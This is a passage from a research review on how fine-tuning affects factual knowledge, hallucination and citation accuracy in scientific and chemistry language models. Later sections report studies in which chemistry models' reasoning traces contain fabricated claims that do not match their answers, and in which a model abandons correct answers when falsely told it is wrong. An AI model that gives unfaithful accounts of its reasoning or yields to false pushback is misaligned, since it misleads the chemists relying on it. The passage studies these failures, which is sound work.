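The penalty's strength, λ, was 1. GRPO penalises drift from an earlier copy in a similar way. With the penalty, the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Applying the penalty to just the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the earlier copy at each position was enough, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The likely tokens include plausible alternative answers, such as other countries, whose scores would otherwise be disturbed by training on the new facts.

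The researchers also tried restricting which weights could change. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices and feed-forward matrices. The feed-forward matrices process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts.

| What training could change | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward matrices only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
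| Attention matrices only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the format of the task and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. Partial training of the feed-forward layers gave intermediate results. In one case, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and got 88.3% of the held-out ones right. Forgetting seems to depend on how much new material the model learns, regardless of which weights store it.

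The paper contradicts itself about attention-only training. An appendix says that training all the attention matrices is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only one type should be trained. But the results it refers to are 93.1% for training all of them and 92.7% for training the best single type. The remark comes in a discussion of the larger models, so it may describe results that the paper doesn't report.

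LoRA gave little protection, but the comparison applied it to every type of matrix, so it does not show what LoRA on the attention matrices alone would do. LoRA can also cause some forgetting when the training data contains no unknown facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, used it at rank 64 to train two models on maybe-known facts only. About 9% of the facts that Qwen2-7B had known well became weakly known or unknown, compared with 1% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these changes would have appeared in any retest, because sorting the facts into categories involves random sampling. About 31% of Qwen2-7B's weakly known facts also moved up a category, although none of them were in the training set.

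The losses were smaller on more ordinary data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. However, the test had only 229 questions, and accuracy after standard training was just 2.6 points lower than before fine-tuning.

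### When false answers appear

All of these experiments start from a finished model, whose pretraining data the researchers could not control. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models first learned which answers were common overall, and only later what was true of each person. As soon as a model began to learn about particular people, it also began to make confident false predictions about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident about them than about the people it had been trained on, so a user or developer could still use its confidence to help spot false predictions.

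The researchers then fine-tuned a model on new people. Its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the collapse. PaLM 2-S and Qwen, by contrast, lost old facts only as they learned new ones. Model size may partly explain the difference. Even when all its fine-tuning facts were unknown, PaLM 2-S still got 95.6% of the highly known facts right at the best stopping point.

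Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also used invented people but started from pretrained models. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and field of study of 2,000 people, but taught it nothing about 1,000 others. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions, using facts about the unknown people for one of the four types of fact and known facts for the other three. Accuracy on the replaced type fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% in the case of birth years. Accuracy on the other three types fell by about 3 points at most.

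Training on a few unknown facts did severe harm when the training set had no known facts of the same type, and much less harm when it had some. Larger models were not safer. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on the affected type of fact was 52% lower in relative terms for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 81% lower for the 8-billion model and 74% lower for the 32-billion model, though the larger models were trained with a different learning rate.

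Writing out intermediate steps did not prevent the damage either. In one task, the model had to recall a person's field of study and then pick out every other letter of the field's first word. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 14.1% when the training examples for that task used unknown people. The harm spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Kaplan and colleagues describe the interference as semantic, but their name-like places also share pieces of text with real ones, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of wording and meaning.

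Dang, Hu and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, trains a model on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% worked much better than mixing the same known facts in at random. The method also helped with types of fact that were missing from the final portion. Training on other facts could hardly restore information that was no longer in the weights, so at least part of the damage must be in how the model retrieves what it has stored.

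The two studies of invented people disagree about the mechanism. Dang, Hu and colleagues found that a model paid less attention to the person's name as its accuracy fell, and that limiting changes in attention reduced the harm. Zucchet and colleagues found stable attention patterns and reproduced the collapse in a simple network with no attention. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that the feed-forward layers are the source, since training those alone caused almost all of the loss. Attention could still shift as a result, because it operates on their output.

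### Does this apply to chemistry?

The most direct chemical evidence comes from *Modular Multi-Task Learning for Chemical Reaction Prediction* (Pang, Zaitoun and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a small model of an older type on C–H borylation, a reaction that replaces a hydrogen on a carbon atom with a boron group. Its products are hard to predict because a molecule often has several hydrogens that are almost equally likely to react. Before fine-tuning, the model predicted the products of ten classes of common reaction with over 90% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, accuracy on all ten classes fell below 1%. With LoRA, it stayed above 80% in three classes and was much lower in others, often between 40% and 65%.

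LoRA also did slightly better on borylation itself, getting 78.3% of products right compared with 69.6% for full fine-tuning. It protected previously learned chemistry better here than it protected encyclopedic facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. A fall to below 1% looks more like a model that has begun to treat every reaction as a borylation than like the loss of individual facts.

In Malikussaid and Nuha's study of Magistral Small, the chemistry assistant's adapters change only the attention matrices. Kaplan and colleagues' results would imply that fine-tuning such a model should do little damage to its existing knowledge but also add few new facts. The gains in validity and feasibility would then come mainly from following the format better and making better use of chemistry the base model had already learned.

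This is an inference, and it may be wrong for several reasons. Kaplan and colleagues trained the attention matrices in full, not through LoRA, and their model was one-sixteenth the size of Magistral Small and does not reason. They also chose the learning rate in experiments that trained all the weights, and a higher rate might let the attention matrices store more. Reactions also follow patterns, so a model may learn something useful about them without storing isolated facts. A developer could test the inference by asking the fine-tuned model for property values that appeared only in its training set.

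If an assistant does take in new facts, the risk to what it already knew could be greater in chemistry. Systematic names recombine a limited stock of pieces, as "Bergadena" does, and the SMILES strings of aspirin and its isomer 4-acetoxybenzoic acid differ by only a few characters. Learning that the isomer melts at 193 °C might therefore disturb what a model knows about aspirin, though none of these experiments tested that.

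*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), the closest comparison, fine-tuned models to match biomedical terms with their database identifiers. A model's existing knowledge of a term was much more likely to degrade if the training set left that term out. How often a term appeared in the pretraining text did not predict whether the model would lose it.

Broader tests often find less forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* reports little to moderate forgetting after further pretraining on code or mathematics, and less in larger models. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* reports no catastrophic forgetting in German clinical models, and sometimes a small gain on general tests. These results are compatible with the losses above, because further pretraining uses large amounts of varied text and general tests rarely cover the facts most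 at risk. In Dang, Hu and colleagues' experiment, a test of the three unaffected types would have shown almost no loss.

The learning rate can also affect how much existing knowledge a model loses. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* describes a method that adjusts the size of each training step according to the model's current loss. When a model learned new facts, its score on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points with standard fine-tuning and by 2.6 with this method.

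## Are scientific models more truthful than the models they were built from?

The experiments on forgetting mostly trained models on isolated facts, many of them about invented people and places, so they don't show whether a finished scientific model, trained on real papers, is more truthful than its base model. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scientific models with the general models they were built from. All seven scored worse than their base models on citations. Their factual claims were slightly less reliable on average, but this varied from model to model.

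### The test

The test, called SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, 500 from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt asks for a 200-word paragraph about one concept, such as silver nanoparticles or the gig economy, and contains no source material. A second prompt then asks the model for references to support its paragraph. Most concepts came from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and those in the arts and humanities came from an online encyclopedia of philosophy.

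Seven of the 18 models are scientific and belong to four families: SciLitLLM (built on Qwen2.5), S1-Base (Qwen3), SciTulu (Tulu 2) and OpenScholar (Llama 3.1), which was designed to search the literature. Another nine are general models, including the seven that the scientific models were built on, and two are commercial models included for reference. None specialises in chemistry, although three of the scientific families were trained on a collection of instructions that includes some chemistry.

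Comparing each model with its own base avoids the common problem of mistaking differences between bases for effects of specialised training. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), for example, three medical models hallucinated in 45–57% of their answers, compared with 21% for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model. But the medical models were built from older bases, such as Llama 2, so their medical training may have had little to do with the gap.

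### Checking the claims

A paragraph can mix true and false statements, so a language model first splits it into short claims. "Aspirin, which Bayer launched in 1899, blocks an enzyme involved in inflammation" would become one claim about the date and another about the enzyme.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues checked the claims in two ways. The main method, OpenFActScore, retrieves the five most relevant paragraphs from the survey paper or encyclopedia article that supplied the concept, and a language model judges whether they support the claim. The score is the share of supported claims, with a penalty for responses that make very few claims. A true claim that the source doesn't mention counts against the model.

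The other method, VeriScore, looks for evidence in Google search results from the past year. Its score also depends on how many supported claims a response contains, relative to a target of 19. To save time and money, the researchers used it on only eight models, including three of the seven pairs.

### Measuring certainty

A separate program rated how certain each sentence sounded, from 1 to 6. "This compound may reduce inflammation" should get a lower rating than "This compound reduces inflammation".

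The researchers also averaged the logarithms of the probabilities each model had assigned to the tokens it wrote. A model that gave every token a probability of 90% would score −0.105, and one that gave every token 80% would score −0.223, so scores closer to zero mean greater confidence. A low score can reflect uncertainty about the facts, but it can also occur when several words would fit equally well.

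### Scoring the citations

A program checked the references by looking up their titles, and any DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), in Crossref, a registry of scholarly work. It accepted a reference if the registered title was at least 90% similar to the one the model gave. It did not check the author, year or journal, or whether the paper supported the paragraph.

Counting real references would favour models that list a great many, so the researchers devised a score called CiteVal. If a response has n references and v of them are real:

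precision = v/n

recall = v/5, up to a maximum of 1

CiteVal = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The 5 is the median number of references per response across all the models. If a model gives eight references and three are real, its precision is 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall is 3/5 = 0.6, so its score is 0.45/0.975, or about 0.46. Without the five invented references, its precision would be 1 and its score 0.75. But a model that gives no references has a recall of 0, the same as one that invents all of them, so CiteVal, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, gives no credit for abstaining completely.

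### Small differences between the groups

The table gives the median scores for the general and scientific models, leaving out the two commercial ones.

| Measure | General models | Scientific models | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims verified against the survey | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Claims verified on the web | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Certainty of wording (1 to 6) | 4.837 | 4.869 | −0.15 |
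| Average log-probability per token | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |
| Valid citations (CiteVal) | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |

All these differences are statistically significant, as expected with thousands of responses in each group, but they are small. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a random response from a general model would score higher than a random one from a scientific model about 54% of the time at an effect size of 0.15, and 60% of the time at 0.36, the largest effect.

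The difference in citations is smaller than it looks. A response with six references, one of them real, scores 0.182. The scientific models' median of zero means that at least half of their responses contained no reference the program could verify. General models also did poorly, and even the best model in the study, Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, averaged only 0.45.

### Uneven results within the pairs

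The next table compares each scientific model with its base, using average scores. The first number in each cell is for the base.

| Scientific model | Claims verified against the survey | CiteVal | References per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
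| SciLitLLM-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
| SciLitLLM-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 7.7 → 5.7 |

Scientific training made almost no difference to SciTulu's claims. For SciLitLLM and S1-Base, the score fell by 0.05 to 0.07, or roughly one more unsupported claim in every 20. OpenScholar did slightly worse when checked against the survey papers but better when checked against the web, where its score rose from 0.604 to 0.629. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think its ability to search probably explains the gain, but their prompts supplied no outside text, so it is unclear whether searching played any part.

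Some of the lower scores may have little to do with truth. SciLitLLM-7B wrote shorter paragraphs than its base model (112 words on average, compared with 136), and the score penalises responses with very few claims. S1-Base-32B made about 30 claims per paragraph, compared with about 25 for its base model, and a survey paper is less likely to mention the extra details.

In every pair, the scientific model had a lower citation score than its base, but it also gave fewer references. SciTulu-7B gave hardly any. Like its base, it tended to copy the two example references from the prompt, which the researchers did not count. SciTulu-70B gave about two per response, and even two real references out of two would score only 0.57, so its lower score doesn't show that it invented a larger share of its references. SciLitLLM-14B offers the fairest comparison because it gave nearly as many references as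 its base, and it scored 0.045 lower.

### Assertive wording and lower confidence

As a group, the scientific models wrote more assertively but assigned lower probability to their own words. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. If so, readers who judge an answer by its tone could be misled.

However, only two of the seven pairs, SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B, show both halves of the pattern. Token probabilities fell in the four smaller scientific models but rose in the three larger ones. The wording became less assertive in both SciLitLLM models and did not change significantly in OpenScholar. Even where the wording became more assertive, the average score rose by less than 0.07 on the six-point scale.

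The make-up of the groups also exaggerates the difference in token probabilities. The general group includes two Llama 2 models that are not part of any pair, and both assigned unusually high probabilities to the words they generated. Excluding them reduces the gap between the groups' average log-probabilities from 0.031 to 0.013.

### How reliable are the measures?

To test the automatic checks, the researchers asked two people in each field to judge 958 claims from the two commercial models. The raters first decided whether a claim was specific enough to check. They accepted a claim that micropores are less than 2 nanometres in size, but disagreed about a claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings, which doesn't say what the coatings are superior to. They then judged whether the evidence supported the claims that both had accepted.

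The raters gave the same verdict on 72% of these claims, but they would have agreed on about 60% by chance. Cohen's κ measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

κ = (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.30

A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a claim was specific enough to check, κ was 0.29.

VeriScore agreed with the raters (κ = 0.27) almost as well as they agreed with each other. This agreement may be inflated, because the raters had read the search results that VeriScore used. OpenFActScore, the only check of factual claims that covers all seven pairs, had a κ of only 0.05, barely better than chance. Random mistakes by the checker would tend to hide a real difference between models rather than create a false one. But if the checker had particular trouble with technical language, it could give unfairly low scores to models that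 write more like scientific papers. The human study can't rule this out, because it included no claims from the scientific models.

It also provides little information about chemistry. The physical science topics were all in computing, such as image recognition, so chemistry appeared only through materials and medicine.

The citation check is more trustworthy. It agreed with a human rater on 104 of 115 references from SciTulu-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some references that passed were still useless. Of the roughly 35 that existed, ten were irrelevant to the topic, and all ten were in the arts and humanities.

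The comparison also can't show what caused the differences, because the models were trained with different methods and with different amounts and mixtures of data. SciLitLLM and S1-Base had further pretraining on scientific documents, while SciTulu was trained mainly on instructions with example answers. Possible causes include the loss of earlier knowledge during further training and errors in the training papers.

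Abu Ahmad and colleagues report "degraded factual reliability across all hallucination types and scientific domains" in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that current methods "do not show improved factual reliability". The conclusion fits the evidence on factual claims better. The abstract's stronger wording fits only the citation scores, which also depend on how many references a model gives.

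### Why chemistry models can still improve

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a task it was trained on without making it more truthful about everything else. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but could not recall anything about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. The gains that Malikussaid and Nuha reported for Magistral Small were in writing valid molecules and feasible routes, which its training examples contained in large numbers but SciFactCheck does not test.

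The choice of measure can even reverse a result. Malikussaid and Nuha found that fewer outputs contained an invented reference after fine-tuning. A model could produce fewer such outputs by citing less often, but this would lower its CiteVal score if it also left out real references.

Independent comparisons in chemistry show both gains and losses. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested 16 models on eight tasks, using the same molecules in nine notations. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, tested 38 models on 5,111 questions about molecular structure. Both studies included ChemDFM-R, ether0 and their base models. The table's first three rows come from Raja and colleagues, and the last three from Bartmann and colleagues.

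| Task | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | ChemDFM-R | Mistral Small (base) | ether0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the molecule that fits a description, in SMILES | 27% | 80% | 51% | 27% |
| Counting atoms of one element, in SMILES | 19.5% | 26% | 36% | 19.5% |
| Counting atoms of one element, in CML | 29% | 21.5% | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| Counting structural features | 7.6% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| Saying which atoms belong to a feature | 1.2% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
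| Writing a molecule that meets requirements | 11.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% | 17.5% |

ChemDFM-R improved most on choosing a molecule from its description in SMILES, the notation that probably dominated its training. CML (Chemical Markup Language) lists every atom and bond separately, which should make counting easier, but ChemDFM-R did worse than its base model in that notation. When Raja and colleagues asked it to write molecules in CML, it produced no valid ones. A developer who tested it only in SMILES would have missed these losses.

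In the table, ether0 improved on its base model only at writing molecules to a given specification, which its reinforcement learning had rewarded. It did worse than its base model at counting, although building a molecule from a formula also requires keeping track of atoms.

Some of these differences reflect a model's ability to give a usable answer more than its knowledge of chemistry. One test by Raja and colleagues measured whether models could identify two structures as tautomers, forms of a compound that differ mainly in the position of a hydrogen atom. Qwen2.5-14B scored 26% when the structures were written in SMILES, well below chance. Part of ChemDFM-R's rise to 92% must therefore have come from learning to give usable answers, as with Chem-R's gain on yields.

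The opposite seems to have happened to ether0. It wrote few or no valid molecules in Raja and colleagues' tests, but it wrote molecules better than its base model in tests by Bartmann and colleagues. The second group adapted their settings to each model and accepted answers in many formats. Even with these allowances, they found that the chemistry models gave the right type of answer, such as a whole number for a count, on average 18 percentage points less often than their base models. They conclude that narrow chemical fine-tuning generally harms reasoning about structure, with ChemDFM-R as an exception.

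### Other sciences

In other fields, too, how specialised models compare with general ones depends on the details. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested models on 204 text-only questions from American astronomy olympiads. The specialised model AstroSage 70B scored 0.33 out of 1, and a general Llama model of the same size scored 0.26.

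Among the smaller models, the result depends on the baseline. AstroSage 8B scored 0.10, well above the 0.02 of Llama 3.1 8B, which was apparently not trained to follow instructions. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older model with that training, scored 0.12. GPT-5.5, a commercial general model, scored 0.71, so comparing a specialised model only with its base is not enough when choosing a model for astronomy.

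Medicine offers a clearer example of improvement. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports that *MedGemma*, a medical model built on Google's Gemma 3, did significantly better than Gemma 3 in every category of hallucination tested. By contrast, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that general models gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time and medical models 51.3%, but that comparison does not match each medical model with the one it was built from.

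A model's test scores can also depend on when in training researchers test it. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a 49-billion-parameter model specialised in fusion research. Its scores on standard tests fell as developers pretrained it further on 17 billion tokens of scientific documents, but recovered after supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples with reasoning traces, 83% of which covered mathematics and general science rather than fusion. A test between the two stages would have suggested that specialisation had damaged the model, but much of that damage was reversible.

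## Can the reasoning that a chemistry model shows be trusted?

Malikussaid and Nuha chose Magistral Small partly because a chemist can read its reasoning trace and look for mistakes. Their paper prints a trace from an early test, in which the model had to make a molecule more soluble in water. According to the trace, the molecule has a naphthalene core (two aromatic rings that share a side), a carboxylic acid and two methoxy groups. A methoxy group is an oxygen atom carrying a methyl group. After comparing three options, the trace recommends replacing the methoxy group at position 4 with piperazine, a ring with two nitrogen atoms, because a basic nitrogen would let the molecule form a soluble salt. The model then gives the new structure:

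`CC(=O)Nc1ccc2cc(CN3CCN(C)CC3)ccc2c1`

| Part of the string | What it represents |
|---|---|
| `CC(=O)N` | An acetamide group, which is an acetyl group on a nitrogen |
| `c1ccc2cc(…)ccc2c1` | Naphthalene |
| `CN3CCN(C)CC3` | A linking carbon, then a piperazine ring with a methyl group on its far nitrogen |

The string is valid and contains naphthalene and piperazine. But its only oxygen atom belongs to the acetamide, which does not appear in the trace, so the new molecule contains neither a carboxylic acid nor the methoxy group that the plan left in place. The piperazine is also in the wrong place, because an extra carbon separates it from the naphthalene and no standard numbering of the rings would make its position number 4.

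The example omits the starting molecule, so a reader can't tell whether the model described it wrongly or described it correctly and then wrote a different molecule. Either way, the reasoning does not lead to the answer. Malikussaid and Nuha present the trace as an example of transparent reasoning that experts can verify, but an expert would have to decode the SMILES string to do so, because the prose alone reads like competent medicinal chemistry.

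### Checking the claims in a trace

One example is little evidence of how common such errors are. In July 2026 Jiatong Li, Yatao Bian and three colleagues published a systematic test of four reasoning models: the chemistry models Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether0, and a general Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Across 16,107 prompts, the models had to write a molecule from a description, describe a molecule, propose starting materials for a product, or create and edit molecules to meet set requirements.

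A program checked each trace in three steps. It first searched the text for names of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule, using a hand-built library of rules that treats synonyms such as "carboxyl group" and "carboxylic acid" as the same claim. It then looked up the RDKit search pattern or structural test for each claim. Finally, it searched the relevant molecules for a match. These depended on the task:

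| Task | What can support a claim |
|---|---|
| Writing a molecule from a description | The description, the model's answer or the reference molecule |
| Describing a molecule | The molecule in the prompt |
| Retrosynthesis | The product or the starting materials the model proposes |
| Creating or editing a molecule | The starting molecule, groups named in the instruction, or the model's answer |

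A claim counts as a fabrication only if nothing in the right-hand column supports it. Suppose the prompt describes aspirin, the model answers correctly, and its trace mentions a carboxylic acid, an ester and an amide. The program finds the first two groups in aspirin but no amide anywhere, so one of the three claims is a fabrication. The fabrication rate is the share of all checkable claims that are fabrications.

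The rule is lenient because a claim that fits the molecule a model writes still passes when that molecule is wrong. The trace from Magistral Small might even pass. If the starting molecule had a carboxylic acid and two methoxy groups, the claims about them would be true of a relevant molecule, although the answer contains neither group.

The program also misses any claim that its rules don't recognise, including most statements about mechanisms or reaction conditions. One of the researchers, who did not know which model had written each claim or what the program had decided, checked 257 of the extracted claims and confirmed that 249 (96.9%) were real claims of the right kind. But nobody read whole traces to count the claims that the program had missed.

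### Right answers with false reasoning

Even the best of the four released models fabricated about one claim in seven. When Chem-R wrote molecules from descriptions, 31% of its exactly correct answers came with at least one fabrication. Across the tests, whether an answer was correct had almost no correlation with whether its reasoning trace contained fabrications. A chemist who confirms that a molecule is right therefore learns very little about the explanation, and has little reason to trust a molecule just because its trace contains no fabricated groups.

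Wang and colleagues designed Chem-R partly to avoid the unstructured reasoning they had criticised in earlier models, which misidentified basic functional groups. Its step-by-step protocols made the traces more orderly, but more than a fifth of the checkable claims were still false. One likely cause is that language models have trouble reading structures from text, so they can reason sensibly about the wrong molecule. *Understanding The Limits Of Text-Only Molecular Reasoning* attributes the failures in its experiments mainly to unreliable interpretation of SMILES strings, not to faulty chemical reasoning.

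Larger general models have a similar problem. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both now have successors. The models had to fill in a template of intermediate steps, such as the type of reaction or the number of rings, so that a program could check each entry. They nearly always followed the template. When asked whether two SMILES strings represented the same molecule, they answered correctly 86.9% of the time, but only 29.9% of their reasoning traces matched the reference on every checked step.

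Two features of this test may exaggerate the gap. A question with two possible answers is easy to get right by luck, and a single wrong entry fails the whole trace. If a trace had five independent entries, each with an 80% chance of being right, only 33% of traces would pass. The reference traces are also questionable, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted them after seeing the correct answers, and a model might reasonably take a different path. But the references can hardly be the main cause of the gap on this task. Guo and colleagues also ran checks that use no reference trace, such as whether a structure is valid, and the eight models passed all of those checks only about 30% of the time on average.

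### Does the trace affect the answer?

A false claim in a trace can do little damage to the answer if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses such claims, Li, Bian and their colleagues selected cases where it had correctly written a molecule from a description and the program had verified a claim about a functional group. They replaced the group in the trace with a wrong one and had the model write its answer again from the altered text. For comparison, they made the same kind of change to the description in the prompt.

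Corrupting the trace turned 5.1% of the same 669 answers wrong (about 34), while corrupting the prompt turned 41.3% wrong (about 276). The model therefore relied mainly on the prompt, and its own statements about functional groups made little difference. One reason may be that the prompt still contained the correct information when only the trace was corrupted. The experiment shows that a false claim in the trace seldom overrides a correct prompt, but a model might depend more on its own claims when the prompt is less informative.

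Some traces also contain SMILES strings, often fragments of a molecule that the model has not finished writing. A trace about aspirin might include `Oc1ccccc1` well before the full structure. The researchers replaced these draft strings with valid but wrong structures and left the prose unchanged. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, counting only answers whose traces contained a draft string. Chem-R-Faithful is a later version of Chem-R that the researchers trained to fabricate less.

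| Model | After corrupting the named groups | After corrupting the drafted SMILES |
|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Chem-R-Faithful | 1.8% | 31.9% |

Replacing a draft with a wrong structure did more harm than replacing it with a blank placeholder, so the wrong draft steered the model towards a different answer as well as depriving it of useful text. In 77% of the Chem-R traces with drafts, the drafts were only partial structures, and corrupting those still made 11.5% of the answers wrong. For Chem-R-Faithful the corresponding figures were 65% and 34.6%. The models were therefore not simply copying answers they had already completed.

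The researchers also estimated how sensitive each answer was to every token in its trace. In Chem-R, a token from a SMILES fragment had 2.5 times the influence of the average token, while words for functional groups had less than average. The pattern was weaker in ether0, at 1.6 times, and weakest in ChemDFM-R, at 1.2 times. ChemDFM-R drafted a structure in only 8% of its correct traces and seems to rely more on verbal cues, such as the name of a molecule's core and the positions of its groups.

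### A scratchpad with mistakes in it

Li, Bian and their colleagues call the trace a "hallucination-prone molecular scratchpad", meaning that it works partly like rough notes. Some of what the model writes there, especially fragments of molecular structure, helps it build the answer. The surrounding sentences look like an explanation, but many are false, and the model may not use even the true ones. This would explain how reasoning can make a model more accurate, as it did for ether0 on several tasks, without making its account of the chemistry reliable.

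The evidence for this view is strongest for Chem-R and the version derived from it, because the researchers did not alter the drafts in ether0's traces. Sensitivity scores can suggest which tokens matter, but only changing those tokens can show whether they affect the answer. The comparison between drafts and named groups is also uneven, because a wrong SMILES fragment introduces more false information than a wrong group name. A fragment specifies many atoms and bonds, whereas "ester" specifies one feature that the prompt may already have mentioned.

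All these interventions started from correct answers, so they show how often a new error in the trace spoils a correct answer, but not how many of the models' ordinary wrong answers began with a false claim. The researchers also did not test whether fabricated claims mislead chemists. This is a reasonable worry, because a chemist deciding whether to spend a week on a synthesis may treat a confidently worded claim about a reactive group as evidence.

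### Signs of second thoughts

Readers may also trust a trace because the model appears to reconsider, with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, examined this in Resonance-8B, a model they trained to predict reaction products. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces from Kimi K3, a much larger model that had access to the correct product while writing them, and then trained Resonance further on its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 42.8%.

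Before fine-tuning, every trace contained at least one phrase that signalled reconsidering. Afterwards only 13% did, close to the 11% in traces from Kimi K3, the teacher model whose writing style it had learned. When asked to consider alternatives, the model used these phrases 2.4 times as often at the first stage of training, but its accuracy did not improve.

Asking the model to think more did not help either. At the same stage, the instruction lengthened the average trace from 488 to 651 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The drop came from answers the scoring program could not read. Accuracy among readable answers rose by about one point, but not at the later stages.

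Aneesh and colleagues then checked the structures in the traces for signs that the model had changed its answer. Only 7–11% of traces contained two or more different structures beyond those in the prompt. In these traces, the final answer matched the last structure the model had written only 36–69% of the time, depending on the stage and the instruction. Some mismatches are harmless, because a trace may end with a by-product or an intermediate, but a reader can't assume that the final answer is the one the reasoning reached.

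The researchers also told the model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers, compared with 3–6% after a neutral request to review them. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers. A chemist who doubts a trace and challenges the model may therefore get a new answer without any new reason to believe it. These tests covered only the 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers' stronger version may behave differently.

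### Paying only for clean traces

Developers can also try to train fabrication away. Li, Bian and their colleagues measured the fabrication rate at four points in the development of Chem-R and its successor:

| Stage | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model | 34.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
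| After reinforcement learning that also requires clean traces (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

The base model already fabricated more than a third of its checkable claims, so chemical fine-tuning did not create the problem. Fine-tuning reduced the fabrication rate, but reinforcement learning then barely changed it, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the answer.

For Chem-R-Faithful, the researchers continued the training with GRPO and a different reward:

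reward = 0.1 · format + 0.4 · answer (only if the trace is clean) + 0.4 · (1 − hallucination/100) + 0.2 · grounding

A clean trace is one in which the program finds no fabricated claim. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 100 and combines fabrications with other faults, such as contradictions and invalid answers. The last term rewards true claims about specific functional groups:

grounding = 2 · (number of true claims, up to 5)/5 · (share of claims that are true)

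Repeating a claim does not increase the reward. Suppose the model writes the right molecule from a description, and its trace contains three true claims and no faults. The reward is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 1.14. A fourth true claim would raise it to 1.22. A false one would lower it to about 0.66, mostly because the model would lose the 0.4 for a correct answer. The fourth claim therefore raises the expected reward only if it has at least an 86% chance of being true. The reward works much like the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose, except that it applies to statements in the trace.

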